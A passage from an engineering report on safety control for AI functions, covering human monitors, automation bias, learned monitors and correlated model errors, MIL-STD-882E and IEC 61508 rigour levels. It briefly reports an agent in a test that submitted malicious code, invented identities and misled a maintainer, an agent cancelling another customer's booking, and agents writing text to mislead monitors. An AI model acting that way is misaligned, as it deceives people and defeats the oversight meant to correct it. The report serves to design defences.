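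A reluctant operator might need reassurance that nobody will punish a false stop, whereas one who no longer recognises danger needs a break or a clearer view. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites an argument that growing reluctance explains much of the decline. This is hard to settle because participants in many standard experiments make too few false alarms for researchers to calculate sensitivity reliably, according to Skinner and Giesbrecht's *Beyond detection rate* (2025). The speed and size of the decline also depend on the task, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, so a laboratory result can't set the length of a shift in the yard.

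NTSB attributed the operator's distraction in the Tempe crash to automation complacency, which means monitoring a system less closely than it requires, typically because it seldom fails. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less well in systems that rarely fail. A long shift doesn't explain the crash well, because the operator had been on driving duty for only about 45 minutes and the show had been streaming for the whole trip.

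The AI function and a human entity are therefore not independent, even if they share no equipment, because the function's reliability affects the person's attention. Suppose the planner creates 20 demands a year and the operator misses 5% of them, which leaves one unhandled. If the developers improve the planner until it creates 2 demands a year, but the operator pays less attention and misses half, the yard still has one unhandled demand a year. Any calculation that keeps the operator's PFD constant while the planner improves is likely to overstate the benefit.

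The NTSB concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues take a more qualified view in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA-led paper on electric aircraft. They cite an influential older report which held that people are poor at passive monitoring, but not at monitoring in general. If so, designers can improve monitoring by giving operators something to do, such as approving each entry to the repair bay. But the task has to keep their eyes on the hazard, and Uber's tablet did not.

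### Automation bias and the moral crumple zone

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own observations. An operator may repeat the AI function's mistake by following a wrong recommendation, or by doing nothing about a visible danger because the machine has raised no alarm.

Information that arrives too late or is hard to understand can make this worse. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) uses the example of a fictional airport where an AI recommends a landing order for aircraft. The controller may find a recommendation incomprehensible or take too long to understand it. After this happens several times, the controller may start ignoring the AI, or following it without understanding why. A controller who follows it blindly no longer provides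 any protection, even though the airport's procedures still list a human check. The paper analyses possible failures, so it can't establish how often controllers would respond in either way.

Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in the decisions that operators accept. An organisation could also plant recommendations it knows are wrong. If an operator rejected all 60 planted errors, the organisation could be 95% confident that the operator would miss fewer than about 5% of similar errors. Operators who expected a test might be more alert than usual, so the planted errors would have to be rare and look ordinary.

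The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a related problem. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little real control over it. This protects the system and the organisation behind it.

Neogi and colleagues describe a similar mismatch, in which one agent has the authority to perform an activity and another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible person must then monitor the other agent in addition to any existing work.

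The Tempe operator fits the description only partly. She could have stopped the car, and she chose to have a television show playing. But Uber had decided to suppress the braking, switch off Volvo's system, remove the second operator and leave most of the recordings unwatched. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and measures against complacency as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and its list of contributing factors covers most of what Uber could have changed.

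Uber also had earlier warnings that its operators were not paying attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, then dismissed nine and retrained nine. It treated each case as individual misconduct and did not change the job, which required people to watch a car that rarely needed them to intervene.

### Where a human entity works well

The best argument for a human entity is that people can handle failures nobody planned for. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major aviation incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctioned in 55% of the incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure to follow. A conventional monitor can only apply rules that somebody has written, so it would have had no rule for many of these cases. The incidents show that pilots can improvise, but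 since the sample includes only successes, it can't be used to estimate how often they fail to.

People and machines also make different mistakes. A tired operator may miss a pedestrian in plain view, while a learned planner may misclassify one because of her coat's colour. An operator who looks directly at the yard, rather than at the planner's map of detected objects, is unlikely to repeat the planner's mistake unless fog hides the pedestrian from both.

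These strengths matter most when there is plenty of time. Suppose an AI function controls a heated tank that takes 40 minutes to reach a dangerous temperature after a fault. If a separate thermometer triggers an alarm within five minutes and cooling takes ten, the operator has 25 minutes to investigate, ask a colleague and act, so 20 seconds of confusion would hardly matter. Because of the alarm, the operator does not have to watch the tank continuously, but can still respond to something the alarm's designers did not expect, such as a valve fitted backwards.

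Remote supervision can work in the same way if the machine first reaches a safe state on its own. The yard truck's brake unit can stop the truck for an unidentified object, and a person then looks at the camera image and decides whether the truck may continue. A slow answer delays work in the yard, but the truck stays where it is. The Cruise car in San Francisco, by contrast, moved before anyone could answer its request for help.

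A human operator needs a rule for judging warnings as well as time to act on them. OpenAI's staff had days to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but they had no such rule for the warnings they received.

### One person supervising several machines

Companies often want one operator to supervise many machines. Neogi and colleagues point out that a person overseeing several fast, heavy automated aircraft would interact with them differently than a pilot or an airline dispatcher does, which raises different safety concerns.

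Suppose one operator supervises five yard trucks, and each needs three minutes of the operator's time per hour for routine matters, such as resets. For any one truck, the other four keep the operator busy for 12 minutes an hour. If demands arrive at random, one in five occurs while the operator is dealing with another truck. For a demand that needs an immediate response, the PFD is then at least 0.2, even if the operator's attention never lapses. With ten trucks, it is at least 0.45.

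Several machines could also need the operator at once, as when heavy rain puts all ten trucks in difficulty and the operator can attend to only one. One person can safely supervise a group of machines if each can stop itself and wait. Any machine that relies on a person to prevent a collision within seconds needs its own operator or an automatic safety control entity.

The Department of Defense's guide to unmanned systems acknowledges that faster and more complex systems will push the limits of safe human command. It allows a human or a machine to oversee one or more systems, and leaves the choice to the commander. The human in command can withdraw a control entity's authority or transfer it to another. The guide also says operators should be trained in what a system can and cannot do, and should understand how to disengage or deactivate one that behaves in unintended ways.

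These precepts mainly address authority and training, two conditions that the Tempe operator met. Under the guide, the precepts are general advice that each programme should adapt, documenting any departure and the engineering reason for it. A programme that assigns ten vehicles to one operator could use the same record to state how many may need help at once and how long each can safely wait.

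## Another AI function in the role

An operator supervising ten trucks can watch only one at a time. A second neural network could process the camera images from all ten, and would do so in the same way however long the planner had run without a mistake. If it could also open the relay that cuts power to a truck's motor, it would be fast and powerful enough to serve as the safety control entity. Showing that it is independent enough is harder, because its builders would probably use the same kinds of data and methods as the planner's builders.

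### What a learned monitor can detect

A network trained on images of people might distinguish them from plastic sheets and predict when somebody is about to step into the truck's path. The brake unit can do neither, so the network could catch some demands that the unit misses and make fewer false trips. The IET, a British professional body for engineers, states in its guidance *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that AI may detect serious threats that were previously undetectable. This benefit may outweigh an occasional wrong decision, though not necessarily where the consequences are severe.

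Software agents create hazards that are even harder to express as a rule. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project. The agent invented online identities to support the change and sent misleading messages to the project's maintainer. A conventional filter can check which addresses an agent contacts, but not whether its messages are misleading. A language model given the agent's task and recent actions has at least some chance of detecting the deception.

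Designers should still look for a rule first. In another of Lu and Bengio's cases, a personal agent moved its user up the waiting list for a gym class by cancelling another customer's reservation. The booking system could have prevented this by checking who owned the reservation, a check that requires no machine learning.

A learned monitor is faster than a person, which is a reason to prefer it, but the brake unit is just as fast. A large language model used as a monitor may need several seconds to review an action, so the agent would have to wait before acting.

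The AI roadmap of EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, also lists monitoring by independent AI agents as a way to reduce the risk from AI that nobody can fully explain, according to datascience.aero's *Certification of AI systems by 2025*. Other options keep humans in command, or have them monitor the results with a backup system available. The article appears to describe the roadmap's first edition, from 2020. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* page now presents version 2.0 and calls it a living document, so the list is stronger evidence of what the agency was willing to consider than of what it would certify today. The rules are still in preparation, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places a rulemaking task on AI trustworthiness in a phase that runs from 2024 to 2027.

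### Correlated errors between models

Buying the monitor from a different supplier is an obvious way to avoid shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. They took hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, they would choose the same wrong answer only as often as chance predicts.

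| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than expected by chance. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 combinations, and rated 450 of these themselves for comparison. The differences between the models' ratings and the human ratings were strongly correlated across models, though such ratings are partly subjective.

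Models from different suppliers agreed only a little less. On HuggingFace, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Two models of average accuracy that shared neither would still give the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. More accurate models agreed more, even after the team allowed for these shared features. On Helm, a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

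These figures measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. Both rates matter for a monitor that answers the same question as the AI function and intervenes if the answers differ. Suppose the monitor is wrong on 30% of the questions that the AI function gets wrong. It misses 10% of the AI function's mistakes if their wrong answers match a third of the time, and 18% if they match 60% of the time.

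Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how often models share mistakes. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and if the answer key contains an error, two models that choose the right answer count as sharing a mistake. Errors in the key would affect accurate models most, so they could explain part of the trend with accuracy. The study also tested language models on exam questions, so it can't establish how often two vision networks would overlook the same pedestrian. It does show that coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models are independent.

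Kim and colleagues then used some of the most accurate models as judges, treating their answers as correct. The judges overrated less accurate models because they marked mistakes they shared with those models as correct. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves because they marked right answers as wrong whenever their own answers were wrong. A learned safety control entity could have the same two faults. It would approve mistakes it shares with the planner, and if the planner became better than the entity, the entity would trip on correct decisions.

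### Measuring the independence of a pair

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to directly measure independence between language models that write software, defend it and test it for weaknesses. Ghanem argues that two organisations can be technically, managerially and financially independent and still have the same blind spots if they license the same model or train on the same public data. Independence therefore depends on the particular pair, and engineers have to measure it for each one.

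For the yard truck, let b(x) be the chance that the planner makes a dangerous error in scene x, and t(x) the chance that the monitor misses such an error there. If nothing else links the two once the scene is fixed, the chance that an error gets past both is

P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E is the average over all the scenes the truck encounters. The first term is the value we would expect if the planner and monitor failed independently. The covariance is positive if scenes that are hard for the planner also tend to be hard for the monitor. Reliability theorists use this positive covariance to explain results like Knight and Leveson's.

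Suppose a tenth of the scenes are hard, perhaps because of low sun or dark clothing:

| | Hard scenes (10%) | Ordinary scenes (90%) | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner makes a dangerous error | 1% | 0.1% | 0.19% |
| Monitor misses a dangerous error | 50% | 1% | 5.9% |
| Both happen | 0.5% | 0.001% | 0.051% |

If the pair failed independently, both would fail together at a rate of 0.19% × 5.9%, or about 0.011%. The actual rate is 4.5 times that, a factor Ghanem calls the coincident-failure ratio, ρ. A ratio of 1 means that the pair fails independently. A ratio below 1 means that they fail together less often than that, because each is strong where the other is weak.

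The same ratio compares the monitor's miss rate on the planner's own errors with its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. If the builders tested the monitor on dangerous errors placed in randomly chosen scenes, they would measure a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.059, but in operation the monitor would miss 27% of the planner's errors. The builders therefore need to test the monitor on real mistakes collected from the planner, and repeat the test whenever they update either model.

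Ghanem lists six things that two models can share: training data, ancestry, training procedure and vendor, surrounding tools and prompts, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Choosing a model from a different vendor changes only the training procedure and vendor, and part of the ancestry. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine language models, in which at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and the models made broadly the same errors. Ghanem also cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues, in which a majority vote among programs from five models achieved less than half the reliability gain possible with independent programs.

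Ghanem hypothesizes that the three roles fail together, but nobody has yet measured ρ across all three. The formula is sound, but a real pair may have a much lower ratio than the invented one above, particularly if the monitor uses a different sensor.

Attackers can also create a common cause of failure. Altered inputs that fool one model often fool others with a similar structure, and poisoned training data affects every model that learns from it. An agent can also write text that misleads a monitor reading its messages. Lu and Bengio suggest sending the monitor copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and having it report along a separate path. This stops the agent from altering the monitor's records, but the monitor still reads the agent's text and can be misled by it.

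The second model is also as hard to verify as the first, but a monitor may not need to be nearly as reliable as the planner. A monitor that fails on one demand in ten (a PFD of 0.1) would remove nine-tenths of the danger, and tests can establish that failure rate far more easily than the very low rates that aircraft need. However, the tests would have to use a representative sample of the planner's errors, and a good planner produces few of them.

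### Classes of AI and levels of use

Under ISO/IEC's report on functional safety and AI, a monitor may use AI, but designers should justify this by considering how independent the monitor is of the main system. One example in the report is a simpler network that learns from the main model's outputs and labelled data to predict how far those outputs can be trusted. Such a monitor could inherit the main model's mistakes, so its independence would depend heavily on the labelled data.

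The report also gives an example scheme for deciding how much scrutiny AI needs. One axis is the level of use, which depends on what the AI does in relation to a safety function. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | Use of the AI | Yard-truck example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network that decides when to brake |
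| A2 | Part of the safety system, but without automatic decisions | A network that reports dirt on the brake unit's sensor |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that helps write the braking rule |
| B2 | A development tool for a function that cannot | A tool that helps write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | The planner, which affects how often the brake unit has to act |
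| D | Outside the safety function, with separation that prevents any effect | A network on its own computer that counts trailers |

The other axis is the class of technology. For Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI using existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. A single product can contain technology from several classes. The software libraries under a neural network may be Class I, while the deep-learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

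A network that serves as the safety control entity on its own is at level A1. If it is in Class II, its builders have to assemble a suitable set of extra requirements and tests. If it is in Class III, the scheme offers no way to justify it. At levels A1 to C, any learning must end before operation, so a monitor that kept learning in the yard could not perform the safety function.

The class depends on the evidence engineers can produce as well as the type of network. A network that detects any object in a fenced lane might qualify for Class II, while one that predicts whether a person is about to step out might remain in Class III. This complicates the case for learned monitors, because the hazards only a learned model can recognise are often the hardest to specify and test.

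The scheme is guidance, and some functional-safety standards forbid AI altogether. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on Part 3 of the planned follow-up, TS 22440, which gives examples of application, on 11 April 2026.

In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), Ladkin objects to the ISO/IEC report's view of AI, in which a learned model holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm queries it to produce an output such as a prediction. Ladkin compares this with NASA's experiments on a modified F-15, in which a neural network helped the pilot keep normal control after the loss of some control surfaces. That network was part of the controller, which sent commands to the actuators. Ladkin concludes that the report's approach doesn't apply to such adaptive controllers, and that any safety function must be placed between the controller and the actuators.

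The objection is sound for adaptive controllers, but it is weaker against the levels and classes, which don't require a separate model and algorithm. The report also allows outputs other than predictions, and Ladkin did not examine those. The distinction still helps in choosing an entity. A monitor that only detects whether somebody is in the truck's path resembles the queried model, and Ladkin's test is whether it is accurate on the queries that the system actually sends. An entity that steers around the person is a controller and has to be accurate throughout its operating range. A learned entity that can only stop the truck is therefore easier to justify than one that can also steer it.

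### EU law on learned safety components

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Part A of its Annex I covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines that contain such systems. Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves, but for anything in Part A they must involve a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a member state, even if they follow every relevant standard.

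The wording clearly covers a monitor that continues to learn in the yard, but less clearly a network whose training ended before the sale. The regulation also requires that autonomous control systems with self-evolving behaviour keep the machine within its defined task and space, and that people can correct the machine at any time. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data on the system's safety decisions and to keep that data for a year.

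As adopted in 2024, the AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, including machinery law, and the product needs outside assessment. A learned brake monitor that falls under Part A would therefore be high-risk too. The duties for high-risk systems include human oversight, and as Ghanem notes, the Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Digital Omnibus has since amended the Act, so manufacturers need to check the current text as well as the new dates.

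Neither law forbids an AI system from performing a safety function. Both require outside assessment and documentation, but the assessor still needs technical criteria, and the ISO/IEC report does not provide them for Class III.

### Three arrangements

A learned model can be the only safety control entity, trigger stops in addition to those of a conventional entity, or advise a person who decides whether to stop. The levels in the table are the closest matches in ISO/IEC's scheme.

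| | AI alone | AI that may only add stops | AI that advises a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what can stop the truck | The network | The brake unit or the network | The operator |
| If the network misses a danger | The truck drives on | The brake unit may still stop it | The operator may still notice |
| If the network raises a false alarm | The truck stops | The truck stops | The operator loses time and perhaps confidence in the network |
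| Level of use | A1 | C | A2 |
| What the builders have to show | That the network catches enough of the planner's errors | That the network cannot weaken the brake unit | That the operator has time and still judges independently |

If the network misses 27% of the planner's dangerous errors, as in the earlier example, then on its own it would miss 5.4 of the yard's 20 demands a year, compared with 0.2 for the conventional brake unit at its middle setting.

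In the second arrangement, a demand goes unhandled only if both miss it:

missed demands per year = 20 × 0.01 × q

where q is the share of the brake unit's misses that the network also misses. If q is 0.5, missed demands fall from 0.2 to 0.1 a year. If the two fail together every time, q is 1 and the figure stays at 0.2. Because q can't exceed 1, the network can't increase the number of missed demands, no matter how strongly its errors correlate with the brake unit's or the planner's. The builders can therefore add it without trusting it, as long as these conditions hold:

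- The network can open the relay but cannot close it, reset it or delay the brake unit.
- It shares no processor, power supply or data connection through which its failure could disable the brake unit.
- Stopping is safe wherever the truck operates.
- Nobody relaxes another safeguard because the network is there.

The last condition is the easiest to break. If the manager responds to the extra protection by switching the brake unit to its tolerant setting, the unit's PFD rises to 0.1. Even if the network still catches half of the unit's misses, the yard has one missed demand a year, five times as many as it had before the network.

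The network also doesn't need the "running by permission" design that suits the brake unit. It can send a stop command when it detects danger. If the network crashes, the truck has the same protection as before, and the yard avoids another source of unnecessary stops.

Winther and Fredriksen argue that an independent conventional safety function turns unexpected AI behaviour into a reliability problem, which usually needs much less rigorous evidence than a safety problem. The same reasoning applies to a network that can only add stops, but such a network can cause many unnecessary ones. If it makes a false trip on 0.5% of the 99,980 harmless encounters, it adds about 500 stops a year to the brake unit's 100. The yard would have 5,000 extra stops for every missed demand the network prevented.

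The extra stops can also cancel the benefit. If staff get annoyed and switch off both devices for 1% of the year, missed demands rise to about 0.3 a year, which is worse than having no network. The break-even point is about 0.5% of the year, or 44 hours. The network therefore needs its own off switch, so that staff can disable it without also disabling the brake unit.

The builders could instead limit the network to slowing the truck to 1 m/s, so that its 500 false alarms would delay the yard's work by about an hour a year. This gives less protection, because the truck could still reach a person the brake unit fails to detect, though most people could step aside at that speed.

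Where stopping is dangerous, as on a public road, the second arrangement's guarantee no longer holds. IET also warns that extra demands can leave a system in an abnormal recovery state with its own risk. In such places, the builders need evidence about the network's false trips before letting it intervene.

The arrangement can also work for software agents. Lu and Bengio propose that supervisory models, conventional controls and independent checks all provide evidence before an agent takes a consequential action. The software around the agent can then allow the action, request a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback. To keep the guarantee of the second arrangement, a supervisory model should be able to block an action but never to override a conventional control's refusal. Lu and Bengio favour a supervisory model that learns only to predict consequences and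 is not rewarded for causing them, which should remove its incentive to manipulate people. They report no test of this design. Developers also report limits to monitoring a model through its written reasoning.

The third arrangement suits slow hazards such as the heated tank, but not the yard truck at full speed, because an operator would respond too slowly even to an alarm. Unlike a network that can only add stops, an adviser can make the yard less safe. Suppose an operator working alone misses 5% of dangers. With an adviser that announces 73% of them, the operator responds to every announcement but begins to treat silence as an all-clear, and misses half of the remaining 27%. The operator now misses 13.5% of dangers, nearly three times as many as before.

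In this example, the AI adviser helps only if the operator misses fewer than about 19% of the dangers it doesn't flag. Ghanem cites research in which people relied less on an AI's answer when they had to make their own judgement first. The tank's operator could read the separate thermometer and record a decision before the AI's advice appears. This takes perhaps half a minute, which is practical at the tank but too slow beside a moving truck.

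## How much rigour is required and what evidence supports it

A temperature alarm on a tank and a brake unit on a truck that moves among people need different amounts of analysis and testing. MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard, bases the amount on how much control the software has and how much harm it could cause. IEC 61508 starts from how often a safety function is allowed to fail.

The military standard MIL-STD-882E avoids giving software a failure probability because developers usually write a program for one application, so it has no historical record from which to estimate a failure rate, unlike a valve or a relay. Analysts who need a number, for example in a fault tree, traditionally assume that the software always fails unless they have analysis to support a lower figure.

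### Control, severity and the criticality index

The standard sorts software into five control categories. The yard-truck examples are invented.

| Category | What the software does | Yard-truck example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no predetermined way for a control entity to detect danger and step in safely | The planner with no brake unit |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | The planner with the brake unit |
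| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity has to complete, with redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition | The planner on a truck that moves only while two different safety devices permit it |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | A display of brake wear for planning maintenance |
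| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor provides safety-significant information | A program that counts trailers |

Engineers then judge how bad the worst credible outcome would be. Catastrophic harm includes a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical harm includes a permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital. Marginal harm costs somebody at least one day of work, and negligible harm costs none. Category and severity together give a software criticality index:

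| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigour, which is the minimum set of analyses and tests:

- **Index 1:** analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing.
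- **Index 2:** do the same without the code analysis.
- **Index 3:** analyse only the requirements and architecture, and carry out in-depth safety testing.
- **Index 4:** carry out safety testing.
- **Index 5:** do nothing further, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software doesn't affect safety.

The yard truck could kill somebody, so its hazard is catastrophic. Without a brake unit, the planner is in category 1 and has an index of 1. Adding the unit moves the planner to category 2, but the index stays at 1 and the planner needs the same analysis. If the worst outcome were only critical, the same unit would change the index to 2, which requires less analysis. The stricter treatment of catastrophic harm makes sense because a single safety mechanism can fail, and then nothing would prevent a planner error from killing somebody.

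Category 3 requires that the planner's command take effect only when a control entity completes it, which the "running by permission" design arguably achieves. The mechanisms must also back each other up for every hazardous condition, so adding a second unit is not enough on its own. Two forward-facing units would not qualify if the planner can also reverse a trailer into someone. Two units that the same fog can blind would not qualify either, because they aren't independent.

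The standard allows a project to go ahead without completing the tasks. If some index 1 tasks are missing, the team has to record the software's contribution to risk as high. The program manager then either pays for the missing work or asks the responsible authority to formally accept a high risk, with the agreement of a user representative.

### The Navy's two delivery robots

Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards used this matrix to argue that developers should reduce the autonomy of AI functions. The robot that must recognise its recipient comes from their fictional programme, which has two identical robots. Pickup trucks carry the robots part of the way, and they then walk, using satellite navigation to follow waypoints from a machine-learned mission planner.

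Near the destination, a neural network takes over and looks for the recipient's side profile in colour and infrared images. Its developers have many synthetic training images but only some real ones. Both robots must arrive at the same time, because the recipient won't wait and the second robot might give its package to someone else. Another learned component adjusts their speed and direction to keep them together.

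The argument for less autonomy runs as follows:

1. Delivery to the wrong person is catastrophic, so a recognition function in category 1 or 2 has an index of 1.
2. Index 1 requires code analysis. For ordinary software, this can include checking that the tests have shown each condition in a decision to affect the result by itself.
3. Existing methods can't analyse a trained network in this way, so the team probably cannot complete the required tasks.
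4. The team should therefore reduce the possible harm or move the function to category 3, where index 2 no longer requires code analysis.

Step 3 is right, although a team could appear to satisfy the requirement. The program that runs a neural network is short and contains few decisions, so tests might well cover all of them. But the network's behaviour also depends on its learned parameters, often millions, which this kind of test coverage doesn't examine.

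Step 4 achieves less than it appears to, because index 2 still requires an analysis of the design. Moving to category 3 removes a task that nobody can do, but nobody has defined what the remaining analysis involves. In a table of stakeholder questions, Nagy and colleagues themselves ask what it means to analyse the architecture, design or code of a network that even its developer barely understands.

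They propose questions that could fill part of this gap. Does the training data represent the conditions in which the system will operate? Would a corrupted message to the algorithm call for extra training? Will someone outside the project review the data? Good answers would make the network more credible but wouldn't give it a failure rate.

Nagy and colleagues also suggest asking whether a human operator could be added to the loop. This helps only if the operator has independent information. Category 2 includes software that displays information on which an operator must act immediately, if a fault in that software would allow the mishap. If the operator sees only the robot's message that it has found the recipient, the recognition software stays in category 2 with an index of 1. The operator needs to see the person's face and have something to compare it with.

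The robots existed only as a design exercise, and the team was still building the software at publication. The paper offers reasoning about the standard but no measurement of how many wrong deliveries a less autonomous design would prevent.

### The burden of proof moves to the entity

Even if the planner reaches category 3, somebody still has to prove that the safety mechanisms work. MIL-STD-882E classes any item that mitigates a catastrophic or critical hazard as potentially safety-critical. If the brake unit contains software, that software needs its own category and index. If nothing else would catch its errors, it belongs in category 1 and requires the full set of tasks.

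Engineers can analyse the brake unit's code. The core of the program compares the square of the truck's speed with a stopping limit, and a reviewer can read every line. The builders analyse this small program instead of a network, for which code analysis isn't possible. If a relay circuit can do the job, there is no code to analyse.

The exchange fails for the delivery robots if the new entity also has to recognise the recipient, because it would need a second neural network with an index of 1 and the team would face the same impossible task again. The Navy paper's advice therefore works only when the entity's job is easier to specify than the AI function's. For the robots, the coded card described earlier would make the entity's job easier to specify.

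There is a different gap when the safety control entity is a person, because the level-of-rigour tasks apply only to software and include no method for judging whether an operator will notice a danger in time. The standard does advise against using procedures, training, signs and protective equipment as the only way to reduce a catastrophic or critical risk. Relying on an operator who has only instructions and a training course comes close to doing this.

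### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 bases the required work on a reliability target. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a tenfold range. It measures reliability differently for functions that act at most once a year than for functions that act more often.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand (PFD), for at most one demand a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for more frequent demands |
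|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The heated tank shows how engineers choose a level. Suppose an AI function overheats the tank once every two years, and the owner will accept an unhandled overheating once in 1,000 years. An automatic heater cut-off then needs a PFD of at most

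0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002

which falls in the SIL 2 band. The figure covers everything from the thermometer to the switch that cuts the heater's power.

Part of that PFD comes from hardware that has failed without anybody noticing. If such failures occur at a rate of λ per hour and staff test the cut-off every T hours, then

PFD ≈ λT/2

Silent failures, like the brake unit's in the earlier example, go unnoticed for half the test interval on average. The approximation holds when λT is small and staff repair every failure they find.

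With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, yearly tests give 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.009. This is within the SIL 2 band but more than four times the owner's target. Monthly tests give about 0.0007, which meets the target.

The formula assumes that the test reveals every failure. Suppose the monthly test operates the switch but never heats the thermometer, so it misses a tenth of the possible failures. If staff find those failures only at an overhaul every ten years, the missed failures add 0.1 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 87,600 ÷ 2, or about 0.009, to the cut-off's PFD. The PFD is then slightly worse than with complete yearly tests. Staff would gain more from heating the thermometer once a year than from operating the switch every week.

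The yard truck's 20 demands a year put it in the table's right-hand column. If the brake unit failed silently, the next demand would come about 18 days later on average, usually well before a yearly test. Nearly every such failure would therefore cause a missed demand, which is why the standard uses failures per hour for such functions. The yard could test the unit before every shift, or have it test itself.

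Testing more often doesn't help with design faults. If the program uses the dry-weather braking figure in the rain, it will pass the same test every morning and still fail whenever it has to act in the wet. IEC 61508 therefore also prescribes methods for developing and checking software, which become stricter at higher levels. A PFD calculated from hardware failure rates is not enough for a supplier to claim a SIL.

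### What a run of successful tests can prove

Testing can also estimate the PFD directly, by placing demands on the entity and counting failures. If the true PFD is p and the demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the PFD is below p, testers need enough successes in a row to bring this chance down to 5%. The same calculation gave the limit of 0.19 for Guardrails' 14 flight scenarios.

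| PFD to rule out | Successes needed, with no failure | Time at the yard's 20 demands a year | Time with 12 staged demands an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 1.5 years | 2.4 hours |
| 0.01 | 299 | 15 years | 25 hours |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 150 years | 250 hours |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 1,500 years | 2,500 hours |

The number of successful tests required is roughly 3 divided by the probability of failure on demand (PFD). A small company can realistically target a PFD of 0.001 by staging demands with a dummy, which takes about six weeks of full-time testing. Each further tenfold reduction in PFD requires ten times as much work.

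The unit also has to be clearly better than the target to be likely to pass. If its true PFD is exactly 0.001, it has only a 5% chance of getting through all 2,995 demands without a failure. Testers can allow one failure, but they then need about 4,740 demands in total. If they fix the fault, they can't count the earlier successes, because those came from different software.

A count of successes also applies only to demands like the ones in the test. Suppose the brake unit misses 0.05% of people by day and 5% at dusk, and a tenth of the yard's demands happen at dusk. The true probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.005. Tests run only by day could easily support a claim of 0.001, about a fifth of the true figure.

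This limitation matters more for a learned monitor than for the brake unit. Engineers can read the brake unit's program and work out which untested situations it will treat like the tested ones. They have much less reason to expect that a network's success with one dark coat will carry over to another.

### A simple channel that may be perfect

Multiplying the planner's failure probability by the entity's to estimate the chance that both fail is unsafe, because the same situations can be difficult for both. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to avoid this problem for one kind of pair in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012).

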